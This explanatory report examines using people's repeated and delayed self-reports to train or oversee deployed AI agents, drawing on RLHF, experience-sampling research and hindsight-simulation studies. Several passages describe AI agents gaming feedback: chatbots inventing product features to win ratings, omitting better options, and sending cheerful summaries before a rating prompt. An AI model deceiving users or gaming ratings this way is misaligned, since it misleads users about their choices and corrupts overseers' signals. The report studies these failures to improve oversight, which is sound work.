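# Continuous self-reports from people as a signal for keeping deployed AI agents aligned

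## What a self-report signal is, and how it differs from ordinary training on human feedback

Continuous self-reports are ratings, diary entries and later reflections that people give over weeks or months about an AI agent that works for them. Developers can use these reports to train the agent or to check on it. They are meant to address a limit of ordinary training on human feedback, which relies on how people judge an answer when they read it, before anyone has acted on it.

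A *deployed agent* is an AI system in real use that takes actions for people, such as editing code, sending messages or buying things. A *self-report* is a person's account of their own experience or judgement of the agent, given as a rating or in words. A *logged reflection* is a self-report that the person writes after some thought and the system stores with its date, such as a diary entry or an answer to a follow-up question. An agent's account of its own performance or inner workings is a different kind of evidence, and this report does not call it a self-report.

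Suppose a family lets an agent reorder groceries every week and book travel. In February, it books cheap flights with a connection for a beach holiday in June. That evening, an app prompts the family to rate the agent, and one parent, pleased with the price, gives it five out of five. This is an *immediate rating*. In June, the family misses the connection and loses a day. When the app prompts them to rate the same booking again, the parent gives it a two and adds a short comment explaining why. This is a *delayed rating*. The family also corrects the grocery order by hand most weeks. Nobody asks them about these corrections, but a developer can treat them as a judgement of the agent too. Behaviour used in this way is *implicit feedback*.

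### How RLHF works

Self-reports would extend or supplement reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer or rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which was used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. The process started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. Paid contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers from a set of about 13,000 prompts.

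Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how people would judge the answer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

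A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the rankings to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to the other. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction. A reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas a parent's rating of "two out of five" is intended to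 have one.

For example, a user might ask for a hotel near the beach. Answer A lists three hotels with prices, and answer B praises one hotel at length. The reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is sigmoid(0.8), or about 69%. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the gap the other way more than twice as strongly.

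The final step maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, π is the model being trained, y is its answer to x, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this change.

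Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often. Its average reward is 0.8 and its penalty is zero. A model that always gives A has an average reward of 1.2, but its divergence from the starting model is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With β = 1, its total after the penalty is 0.51, which is lower than the starting model's 0.8. The best policy for that β gives A 69% of the time, for a total of 0.88. With β = 0.2, the same divergence carries a smaller penalty, and the best policy gives A 98% of the time.

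Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model against a reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and checked the results against human preferences. As the model was optimised further, its summaries improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred.

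### From game clips to present-day post-training

Early RLHF work had a tighter feedback loop than the language-model recipe. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. While the agent acted and learned from the predicted reward, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward predictor learned from all the comparisons so far. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during the agent's training improved its performance and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

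Since at least 2017, training on human feedback has included asking people for new judgements as the agent changes. Those judgements were short-sighted, but this did little harm when people were judging whether a simulated robot had done a backflip.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback in *post-training*, the training that developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. Lambert describes the main additions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers using written principles. Other forms of AI feedback also replace some human labels, and developers give AI judges rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt. For mathematics and code, developers often use checkable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

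Cost explains part of the shift. Lambert estimates that one item of human preference data costs a dollar or more, and one item of AI feedback less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, while AI feedback is consistent but prone to systematic error. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) agree in *Who's in Charge?* that post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but write that human feedback still plays a central role. They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model that does well on them may not serve people's long-term interests.

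These additions are of limited help to the household agent. A program can check that the flight was within budget and on the right dates, but not whether the saving was worth getting four people to an airport before dawn.

### When the user is the judge

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model was trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors, who were not the users who had written most of the prompts and could not see how the answers would be used. The contractors were paid, followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At one stage the researchers also asked them to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs. A person who has lived with the outputs for a month can answer that question with much less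 speculation.

| | RLHF with paid annotators | Continuous self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Someone hired to judge model outputs | Someone the agent works for |
| What they have seen | A prompt and several answers | Some of the agent's actions and, later, some of their results |
| When they judge | On reading the answers | During or just after an interaction, and again once results are known |
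| How often | Usually once per set of answers, in batches | Repeatedly, sometimes about the same action |
| Do they bear the consequences? | No | Yes: they pay, travel and live with the purchases |
| What happens to the answer | It trains a reward model, which then scores new outputs | It changes the agent, or informs a decision about whether to step in |

The columns describe typical cases, and real ones don't always fit neatly. RLHF often involves repeated data collection. Lambert describes data contracts with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and counts 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. But each delivery contains judgements of new outputs, and annotators don't learn how earlier answers turned out. Many products also ask their own users for a thumbs up or down. These ratings come from the right people, but users still give them when they read the answer. Such ratings also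 carry risks, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew because the model had become flattering.

Bearing the consequences also doesn't make a person well informed. The parent who gave five out of five in February did not know that the agent had passed over a later flight that cost twenty euros more, and may still not know in June.

The number of reports is a harder constraint. A household that answers one question every week for six months provides 26 answers. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts, and people ranked four to nine responses to each. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, so the full set contained at least roughly 200,000. One household can't provide enough data to fit a reward model of that kind. Developers would have to pool reports across many households or use each report in some other way, such as a written note that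 the agent consults before it books.

The form of the answer differs too. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between comparisons, which give an order, ratings, which also give a strength, and written comments. Ratings carry more information in principle, but people use scales inconsistently. In the survey's analysis of HelpSteer3, a public set of human preference data, the choice between two answers provided most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference. Scores and comments added little, though comments helped explain why annotators disagreed. This result favours simple questions for learning which text people prefer when they read it. It does not easily apply to the family's three lines about the missed connection, because they contain a fact that no annotator could have known.

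A standard reward model also cannot represent a change of mind. Its only inputs are a request and an answer, so it must give the February booking a single score, although the parent first rated it five and later two. An average of 3.5 would match neither rating. Developers would have to choose which report to use, or give the model the outcome as an extra input.

### Training signal and oversight signal

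A self-report is a *training signal* when developers use it to change the agent. It is an *oversight signal* when someone keeps it out of training and uses it to judge the agent and decide whether to step in. Product teams already face this choice. Lambert notes that when an application asks users to pick between two answers, the company may train future models on the picks or use them only to compare its models.

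The parent's delayed rating of two out of five could serve as a training signal or an oversight signal. As a training signal, it is combined with reports from other households and makes the agent less likely to book early flights with tight connections. As an oversight signal, it goes to a person with authority over the agent, who might require it to ask before buying non-refundable tickets.

The case for keeping the roles apart is that training on a measure weakens it as a check. Once an agent has learned to raise its weekly rating, a higher rating is poor evidence that it serves the family better, since it may only have learned to send a cheerful summary just before the app asks for a rating. Stiennon and colleagues' result has the same structure. The summariser was learning to raise the reward model's scores, so human judgements showed that the summaries were getting worse, but the scores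 could not. Keeping the roles apart leaves less training data, because every report that developers hold back for checking is one fewer to learn from, and the household provides only 26.

Both uses follow the same loop:

ask → answer → interpret → update → act → ask again

The app sends a parent a question about the February booking, which the parent answers or ignores. A person or program then has to interpret any reply, since a rating of two might reflect the parent's view of the agent, the airline or a spoiled week. The resulting update may change the model itself or only its stored instructions. If the report is used as an oversight signal, this step is instead a decision about what the agent may do, and the report stays out of the training data. The agent then acts on the next request, and the app sends a question about that.

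Mistakes can feed back through this loop, because each action affects what the family experiences next and therefore what it reports. Standard RLHF for language models mostly lacks this loop. As Lambert explains, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the model's previous answer. Developers can model longer exchanges as a series of steps, but the series normally ends with the conversation, months before the family's trip.

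### Published attempts at a loop over months

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no published deployment that feeds people's delayed self-reports back into an agent over months. The search did not include news or company websites, where a commercial system would be more likely to appear. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, similarly had no results from long-running agents to compare with, because earlier methods had gone through only a single round of improvement on fixed benchmarks.

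Kongsilp's own experiments come nearest in length, with simulated users. Small language models worked as shopping and customer-service agents on 30 new tasks a day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. There were 127 runs, the longest covering a simulated year. In some runs, the judge was a separate small model that read the user's reaction. One version of this judge classified polite remarks about failed attempts as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of a judge that had access to the true outcome, but by day 60 they had slipped to the level of a model that judged its own attempts.

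In the customer-service tasks, the customer could not see whether the agent had done the job, and 80% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The simulated users reacted right after each attempt, so it is unclear whether asking them later would have caught those failures.

Other studies train agents on user feedback over shorter spans. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the agent receives one score and one comment per task, again from a user simulator. In one set of tests with degraded feedback over 320 tasks, the untrained agent scored 21.3. The trained agent scored 28.95 when the comments were misleading 80% of the time, and 29.1 when it received only scores. A version that learned without the user's feedback scored 28.2, so under these conditions the feedback accounted for less than one point of the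 nearly eight-point gain. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) is closer to the household's situation. Its agent learns from shoppers' behaviour and from the corrections they make during the conversation. Training on behaviour improved its recommendations, training on corrections improved its handling of objections, and training on both worked best.

Studies that question real people repeatedly tend to treat the answers as measurements. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports on a companion agent over 14 days and analyses how several seven-point ratings for each session changed from day to day. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants used a chatbot for four weeks and answered questions each week. The bot drew on their past conversations in later sessions, while the study used the weekly answers to track how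 their view of the bot changed.

*A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for agents that follow up with patients and adapt as their goals change, and argues that most current systems do too little to support what users intend or to foster accountability. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from eight real users over two weeks with a browser extension called BITE, which does not update the underlying model.

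## How reports are collected from people using an agent

Psychologists have collected repeated self-reports since at least the 1970s. Their methods differ mainly in what prompts a report, which can be a random signal, a schedule, an event or the person's own routine. AI products tend to use simpler methods, like a thumbs up or down next to an answer or a short survey after a session. The family's agent could use either approach, and the choice affects which of its mistakes the developer learns about.

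### Methods from psychology

*Experience sampling* is a method of repeatedly asking people about their experience as they go about their lives. Health researchers call it ecological momentary assessment. In the random version, a phone prompts people at unpredictable moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, divided the day into 90-minute blocks and sent one prompt at a random moment in each. At each prompt, participants noted what they had done since the last one.

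Random prompts give a good picture of ordinary days, but they interrupt people and rarely coincide with unusual events. If the app asks a parent about the agent at random times, the developer will learn whether its grocery orders are a nuisance, but the question will almost never arrive while the parent is dealing with a missed flight.

Fixed prompts come on a schedule, such as every hour or every Sunday evening, and often cover everything since the last report. People can plan around them, and the answers are easy to compare from week to week. The longer the gap between prompts, the more each answer depends on memory.

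In event-triggered sampling, people report whenever a specific event happens, such as an argument or smoking a cigarette. This suits rare events, but people have to notice the event and remember to report it, and a vague definition leaves them unsure what counts. Software can detect some events for them. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, used a fitness tracker to send a survey after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking. Detection is even easier with a deployed agent, because it can log its own purchases and bookings. The BITE browser extension also uses event-triggered follow-up.

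The trigger for a report can affect what people say as well as how often they report. In one comparison that Cobb and Gross describe, Dawood and colleagues found that people reported more pleasant and more intense feelings after events than at random moments. Himmelstein and colleagues, however, found the two methods equivalent for studying social interactions. If a developer switches from random to event-triggered questions, the average rating may therefore jump even if the agent hasn't improved.

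A diary leaves more up to people, who write an entry once a day or whenever they have something to record. Diaries can capture problems nobody thought to ask about, as well as people's reasons. But they take effort, and one participant in Cobb and Gross's study kept forgetting to write.

In the *day reconstruction method*, which Kahneman and colleagues developed, people look back on the previous day, divide it into episodes, name each one briefly, and answer questions about what happened and how they felt. This covers the whole day without interrupting it, but it can miss small events. Cobb and Gross compared three methods over one day with 17 people. With random prompts, episodes averaged 80 minutes and the shortest was five minutes. With day reconstruction, they averaged 110 minutes and the shortest was 30. Each group had only five or six people, but Cobb and Gross cite an earlier comparison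 by Kim and colleagues that also found day reconstruction inaccurate about time.

For the household, a similar exercise could show a parent a list of the agent's actions from the day before and ask about each. Without the list, the parent would probably remember that the milk never came, but not the three minutes spent undoing a substitution.

### How often people answer

*Compliance* is the share of prompts that people answer. Williams, Lewthwaite and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors*, estimated it at 81.9% across 68 datasets from adults. A later review, *Understanding health behaviours in context*, found 81.4%. In the wider set of 105 studies that Williams and colleagues described, the median study lasted seven days and sent five prompts a day. About 80% of the studies trained their participants, and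 63% offered money or another incentive.

People seem to answer a larger share of prompts when they are asked less often. Among people without a clinical condition, Williams and colleagues found compliance of 87% with one to three prompts a day, and 77% to 79% with more. It fell to 63% when a prompt contained more than 26 questions, though only four data sets had prompts that long. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, a review of studies with adolescents and young adults, reports average compliance of 91% for daily diaries and 77% for several prompts a day.

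Williams and colleagues also calculated a burden score for each study, which did not predict compliance. The score multiplies the number of days, prompts per day, questions per prompt and types of prompt, so a 14-day study with five random prompts a day and 12 questions in each scores 840. One likely reason for the result is that people who would find a demanding study too much never join it. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites a meta-analysis by Morren and colleagues in which only 53% of the people recruited chose to enrol. If 53% enrolled and answered 82% of their prompts, researchers would get about 43% of the answers they would have had if everyone they approached had enrolled and answered every prompt.

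In Bouchan and colleagues' study, 626 adults received an average of 11.5 surveys a day and had 15 minutes to answer each one. Compliance was 63.4% overall. It was higher for surveys that followed an activity (66.4%) than for those at random times (61.4%), and lower at weekends and in the evening. Sunday evening falls in both of these low periods, so an app that asks a family to look back on its week then could leave the question open until Monday night.

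A household would be answering for six months, far longer than most of these studies lasted. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, Howard and Lamb (2023) followed 196 students for 14 weeks. They sent each student up to 13 surveys a weekend, 182 in all, and paid a dollar for each one completed. Compliance fell from 88.9% in the first week to 70% in the last. The most reliable group, just over a quarter of the students, stayed above 90% throughout, while a middle group fell from 90% to 51%. Personality, mental health and demographic measures taken at the start did not explain the difference.

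The students in Howard and Lamb's study also skipped some surveys more than others. Compliance was highest for the longest survey, which had up to 45 questions, arrived in the morning and stayed open for four hours. It was lowest for a midday survey that included a tedious reaction test and stayed open for two hours. Surprise bonuses of $5 did not raise compliance, and students who won a $25 gift card completed fewer surveys the following week.

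Steady payment and personal contact may help people continue. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, adolescents completed 82.8% of their daily questionnaires over 100 days. They earned one euro for each, and researchers contacted anyone who missed three in a row. Howard and Lamb cite research that tracked three groups of students for 35 to 62 days. Compliance was 76.7% among students who received money, 71.4% among those who received a prize, and 32.8% among those who received only course credit. A household app would probably offer neither money nor course credit, so its users would likely complete fewer than 80% of their reports.

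### What AI products ask

AI products usually ask for feedback on a particular output. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, mostly popular ones, and found feedback tools in 32, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. The most common was a thumbs up or down, often followed by a list of preset reasons and a box for comments. Almost all the tools asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Many let users judge a single written response, but few let them judge a whole conversation. Feedback on single responses is a poor fit for an agent, because a bad outcome may result from several steps that each looked reasonable.

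The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, to assess 12 of the products. Each employee assessed three, using 11 criteria such as clear wording and ease of navigation. The employees found labels such as "How'd we do?" vague and preset reasons such as "Being lazy" hard to interpret. Most products did not explain what would happen to the feedback, who would see it or what other data would go with it.

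Thirteen eBay users tried a clickable mock-up of a new feedback tool. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as a biased or inaccurate response, and tried to report the problem. They disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rated the feature's latest output or the feature as a whole. Some users with a serious problem to report ignored the buttons and looked for customer support or a reporting link. Users also found the scope of a five-star scale unclear, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". Most users liked having preset reasons, and several thought the company would be more likely to act on feedback that combined a preset reason with a written comment.

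Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a label that makes clear what the user is judging. The form should then offer six to eight preset reasons, including "Other", and an optional comment box. They also recommend a separate way to report serious problems, a clear explanation of how the company uses feedback, and a few seconds for users to withdraw feedback after sending it.

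This is useful evidence about whether people understand a feedback form the first time they see it, but not much evidence about whether they would still use it in the twentieth week. The test used imagined problems, and five of the 13 users used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay also had a stake in the work. It funded two of the four authors, employed the other two and reviewed the manuscript, although the authors from outside eBay ran the user tests. Frik and colleagues argue that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not enough for autonomous agents, whose users increasingly watch the system work instead of instructing it and checking each output.

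### What happens to the answers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts users to rate a whole session with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation, Anthropic records only the rating, not the conversation or any other session data, which protects users' code but limits what Anthropic can learn.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug, and it deletes a settings file the programmer still needed. The programmer gives the session a low rating. If low ratings rise from 8% to 12% of all ratings after an update, Anthropic can see that something may have gone wrong, but it cannot tell from the ratings whether people objected to deleted files, slow tests or something else. If the record contains only the rating, Anthropic also cannot follow one person's ratings over several months.

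Claude Code may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session transcript. If the programmer agrees, Anthropic receives the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that did part of the work) and the session log. Someone could find the deleted file in these records, but would still have to work out whether it caused the low rating. Anthropic says it won't train its models on either the rating or the transcript. Different rules apply when users send a report with the /feedback command.

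Administrators at organisations on Claude's Enterprise plan can also survey their staff. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes the survey as a small card that appears at a natural break in the work and takes about 90 seconds to complete. The default questions cover the most valuable thing the person has done with Claude recently, how Claude changed the time it took, a habit colleagues should copy, and what would break or slow down first if the team lost access.

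| Method | What the recipient gets | How long it is kept | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session question in Claude Code | The rating | No period given | Anthropic |
| Transcript request after the rating | The conversation, subagent transcripts and session log | Up to six months | Anthropic |
| /feedback command | The user's feedback and the full conversation, including code | Transcripts: five years | Anthropic |
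| Enterprise survey | Answers, time, email address, group and where the person answered | The organisation's own setting | The organisation's administrators |

Unlike the session question, the Enterprise survey lets administrators see who answered and read their reasons, but the export does not link an answer to a particular session. Each person sees a given survey only once, so an organisation that wants to follow its staff over time has to create a new survey for each round and match the answers by email address. The default questions are mostly about benefits, and none covers whether Claude did something the person did not want. Administrators who want to use the survey to check on an agent would need to add a question about that.

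### Designing questions for the household

The family's app could start by asking them to rate how well the agent served them that week. If the wording stays the same, the developer can track the answers over time. But a three out of five could mean a mediocre week, or a perfect grocery order and a terrible hotel booking. More specific questions could help the developer learn what to fix, such as whether the agent bought anything the family did not want or acted without checking with them when it should have.

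Some experimental evidence supports asking for specific feedback. Frik and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues on dialogue systems, in which feedback on individual parts of a system improved learning more than feedback on the overall output, and a combination of feedback types worked best. But each added question takes more of the parent's time, and a fixed list covers only the problems the developer expected.

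A rating takes a second and is easy to average, while a free-text comment can explain the reason for it, such as a connection that was too short for a family with two suitcases. The comment should be optional, because Frik and colleagues warn that people who think they have to write something may leave without even giving a thumbs up or down. A thumbs up or down also records less detail than a numeric rating. It could show the parent's change from five to two in the flight example, but not a slow decline from five to four.

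Deciding which actions to ask about is harder. Suppose the agent takes 40 actions in a typical week, mostly choosing groceries, with an occasional substitution, refund request or booking. Asking about one random action each week would sample its ordinary work fairly, but a flight booking would have only a 1 in 40 chance of being picked in the week it happened. Random sampling could also miss common problems. If 5% of the agent's actions were unwelcome, there would be a 36% chance that 20 answers about random actions included none of them (0.95 to the power of 20).

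Across 1,000 households, the same schedule would produce about 20,000 answers, enough to estimate the overall rate of unwelcome actions to well within one percentage point if people who skip the question have similar experiences to those who answer.

To catch rare but serious mistakes, the app could also ask whenever the agent makes a non-refundable purchase, spends over €100 or takes an action that the family later reverses. The developer should analyse these answers separately from the random ones, because combining them would give expensive or disputed actions far more weight in the average than they have in the agent's ordinary work.

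The table below shows what one parent would have to do under different schedules over 26 weeks. The last two columns use the compliance rates for students who received money and those who received only course credit.

| Schedule | Prompts a week | Prompts in 26 weeks | Answers at 76.7% | Answers at 32.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weekly prompt | 1 | 26 | 20 | 9 |
| Weekly prompt plus one about a notable action | 2 | 52 | 40 | 17 |
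| One prompt a day | 7 | 182 | 140 | 60 |
| A prompt after every action | 40 | 1,040 | 798 | 341 |

The bottom row is almost certainly too optimistic, because few people would tolerate 40 prompts a week from a shopping app. Bouchan and colleagues' surveys of eight to 17 questions took about two minutes, so a prompt with three questions might take half a minute. The parent would then spend one minute a week on two prompts, or 20 minutes on 40, which might be more time than the agent saves. Two prompts a week seems a reasonable starting point. One would be about a randomly chosen action and include the overall question, and the other would be about a notable action, when there is one.

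Each prompt should give the action, its date and its price, so the parent knows what to judge. The app should store the answer with an identifier for that action, which avoids the problem with Claude Code's bare ratings without requiring the developer to keep whole conversations. The app also has to keep a record of the action long enough to ask about it later. Anthropic normally keeps Claude Code data for 30 days for commercial customers and for consumers who have not let Anthropic use it to improve its models. Under a similar rule, the household service would have deleted the details of the February booking before the end of March. A one-line record of the flights, the price and the alternatives would be enough to ask a useful question in June.

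By then, the parent may have stopped answering. In Howard and Lamb's study, compliance fell by about 1.5 percentage points a week. At that rate, a parent with an 89% chance of answering in February would have about a 64% chance in mid-June, when the family has just missed its connection. The app may do better to skip some routine grocery questions in the spring, so that the parent is still willing to answer the one about the flight.

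## Asking again after the consequences are known

The parent's answer in June matters because the rating of five out of five in February was partly a forecast. The parent had seen a price, the flight times and the agent's description of the connection, but nobody had flown yet, so most of what the rating was supposed to measure had not happened.

An agent can therefore raise an immediate rating by booking a better trip or by making the parent expect one, and training on immediate ratings rewards both. This can teach a model to invent or exaggerate an option's good points and leave out its bad ones, a habit that *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls *positive illusion*. People rate the conversation highly but make a bad choice, which they discover only later.

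*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry beyond purchases. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first with AI while their expertise slowly eroded. A specialist rating the AI in the first month would have had little reason to rate it poorly.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two quantities that separate what a person expects from what is likely to happen. Both use the same measure of how well things go for the person after the conversation:

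U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are how good each later step is for the person, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Let EU(s) be the expected value of U if the world is in state s when the conversation ends. Then:

foresight value = average of EU(s), with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of EU(s), with s drawn from a model of the world that does not take the conversation as input

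The agent's words can still affect what the person does next, such as whether they buy the ticket, but in the model those words can't affect how well the ticket turns out.

Suppose the family values a cheap trip at 1 if it goes to plan and −2 if they miss the connection, and values a more expensive flight with a long, safe connection at 0.6. If people make the tight connection 70% of the time, the cheap booking is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. But if the agent calls the connection comfortable, the parent may think the chance of making it is 95%, which gives the cheap booking a foresight value of 0.85 and ranks it above the more expensive one. The cheap booking's hindsight value stays at 0.1 whatever the agent says, so an agent trained on hindsight value would learn to book the more expensive flight.

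The world model doesn't have to be exact, because the more expensive flight scores higher as long as the model estimates the chance of making the connection at below about 87%. Liang and colleagues argue that the agent has no incentive to distort a prediction that its words can't influence. That removes the reward for persuasion, but an agent can still exploit a fixed error in the model. If the model overestimates the chance of making tight connections at one airport, training will favour bookings through that airport.

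Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight helps. If an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible values of a step. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, this limit halves about every seven weeks. It is a worst case, though, and a poor guide to when an app should ask about a particular booking. The family learns almost nothing about its connection for months, then nearly everything in one afternoon.

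### Training on simulated outcomes

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows evaluators a simulated outcome, because making people live with bad purchases to train a chatbot would be slow and hard to justify. A chatbot advises a customer, who picks one of three options or none. A language model then generates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. After seeing this outcome, an evaluator says which of two chatbots gave better service. In the comparison method, which Liang and colleagues call RLHF, the evaluator makes the same judgement without seeing the outcome.

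No people gave feedback during training. One large model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the service. The chatbots were smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

In the three tasks, the chatbot advised a customer on products, restaurants or online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot could see the full list, while the customer had to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's *true utility* as 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option without the required feature. For a suitable option, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

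In the shopping task, Llama 2 7B trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, which means customers would have done better to leave without buying. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and said it had 8K, although the listing did not specify the resolution. The one trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K. In the restaurant and course tasks too, training on immediate feedback raised ratings but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

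Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people in the United States, with half using each version. Each person had to look for one product with a required feature. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

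| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer with only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either one. Among people who used the RLHF version, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

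This is strong evidence that learning the outcome changes people's ratings, and that a model trained with simulated outcomes gives better advice in this setting. It is weaker evidence about the effect of waiting, because the typical participant finished in under five minutes. Participants were also shopping for an assigned product and did not have to live with their choice.

The simulator's task was also easy, because it mainly had to determine whether a listed product had a listed feature. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70B world model with the chatbot's own 7B model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Predicting in February whether a family of four will make a connection in June is much harder, and a small loss of accuracy could matter more there.

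To check the simulated judge, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to evaluate each of ten shopping scenarios. The majority agreed with the judge every time. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%, and a majority vote hides individual differences that matter to a particular household.

The chatbot could also exploit hindsight feedback by omitting better options, because in most of the experiments the evaluator learned only about the option the customer had chosen. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model and omitted a suitable one at $770. The racks would have adjusted as promised, so the customer would have had no reason to complain, although the true utility was only 0.81. The family is in the same position if it never learns about the later flight that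 cost twenty euros more. A follow-up question should therefore include the alternatives the agent passed over as well as the result of the one it chose.

### Delayed ratings from real users

BITE, the browser extension from Gebreegziabher and colleagues, collects second ratings of real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It does this in five steps:

1. A language model sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, or into "other". In a test on 200 conversations, it chose the right category 77% of the time.
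2. If the topic is one of the nine, a pop-up asks the user to rate the response on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust. The user can ignore it.
3. When the user later opens an email in Gmail, BITE checks whether it has the same topic and similar wording.
4. If it does, BITE shows the original exchange, asks whether it influenced the user's decision, and invites new ratings.
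5. BITE asks for permission to share the user's browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email.

The wording check divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The result has to exceed 0.5, so two texts with 100 distinct words each must have at least 67 in common. A booking confirmation with 60 distinct words could never match a conversation with 300, even if the conversation contained all 60. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also point out that a match doesn't prove the user acted on the advice. The household app could avoid both problems by scheduling the question for the day after the flight.

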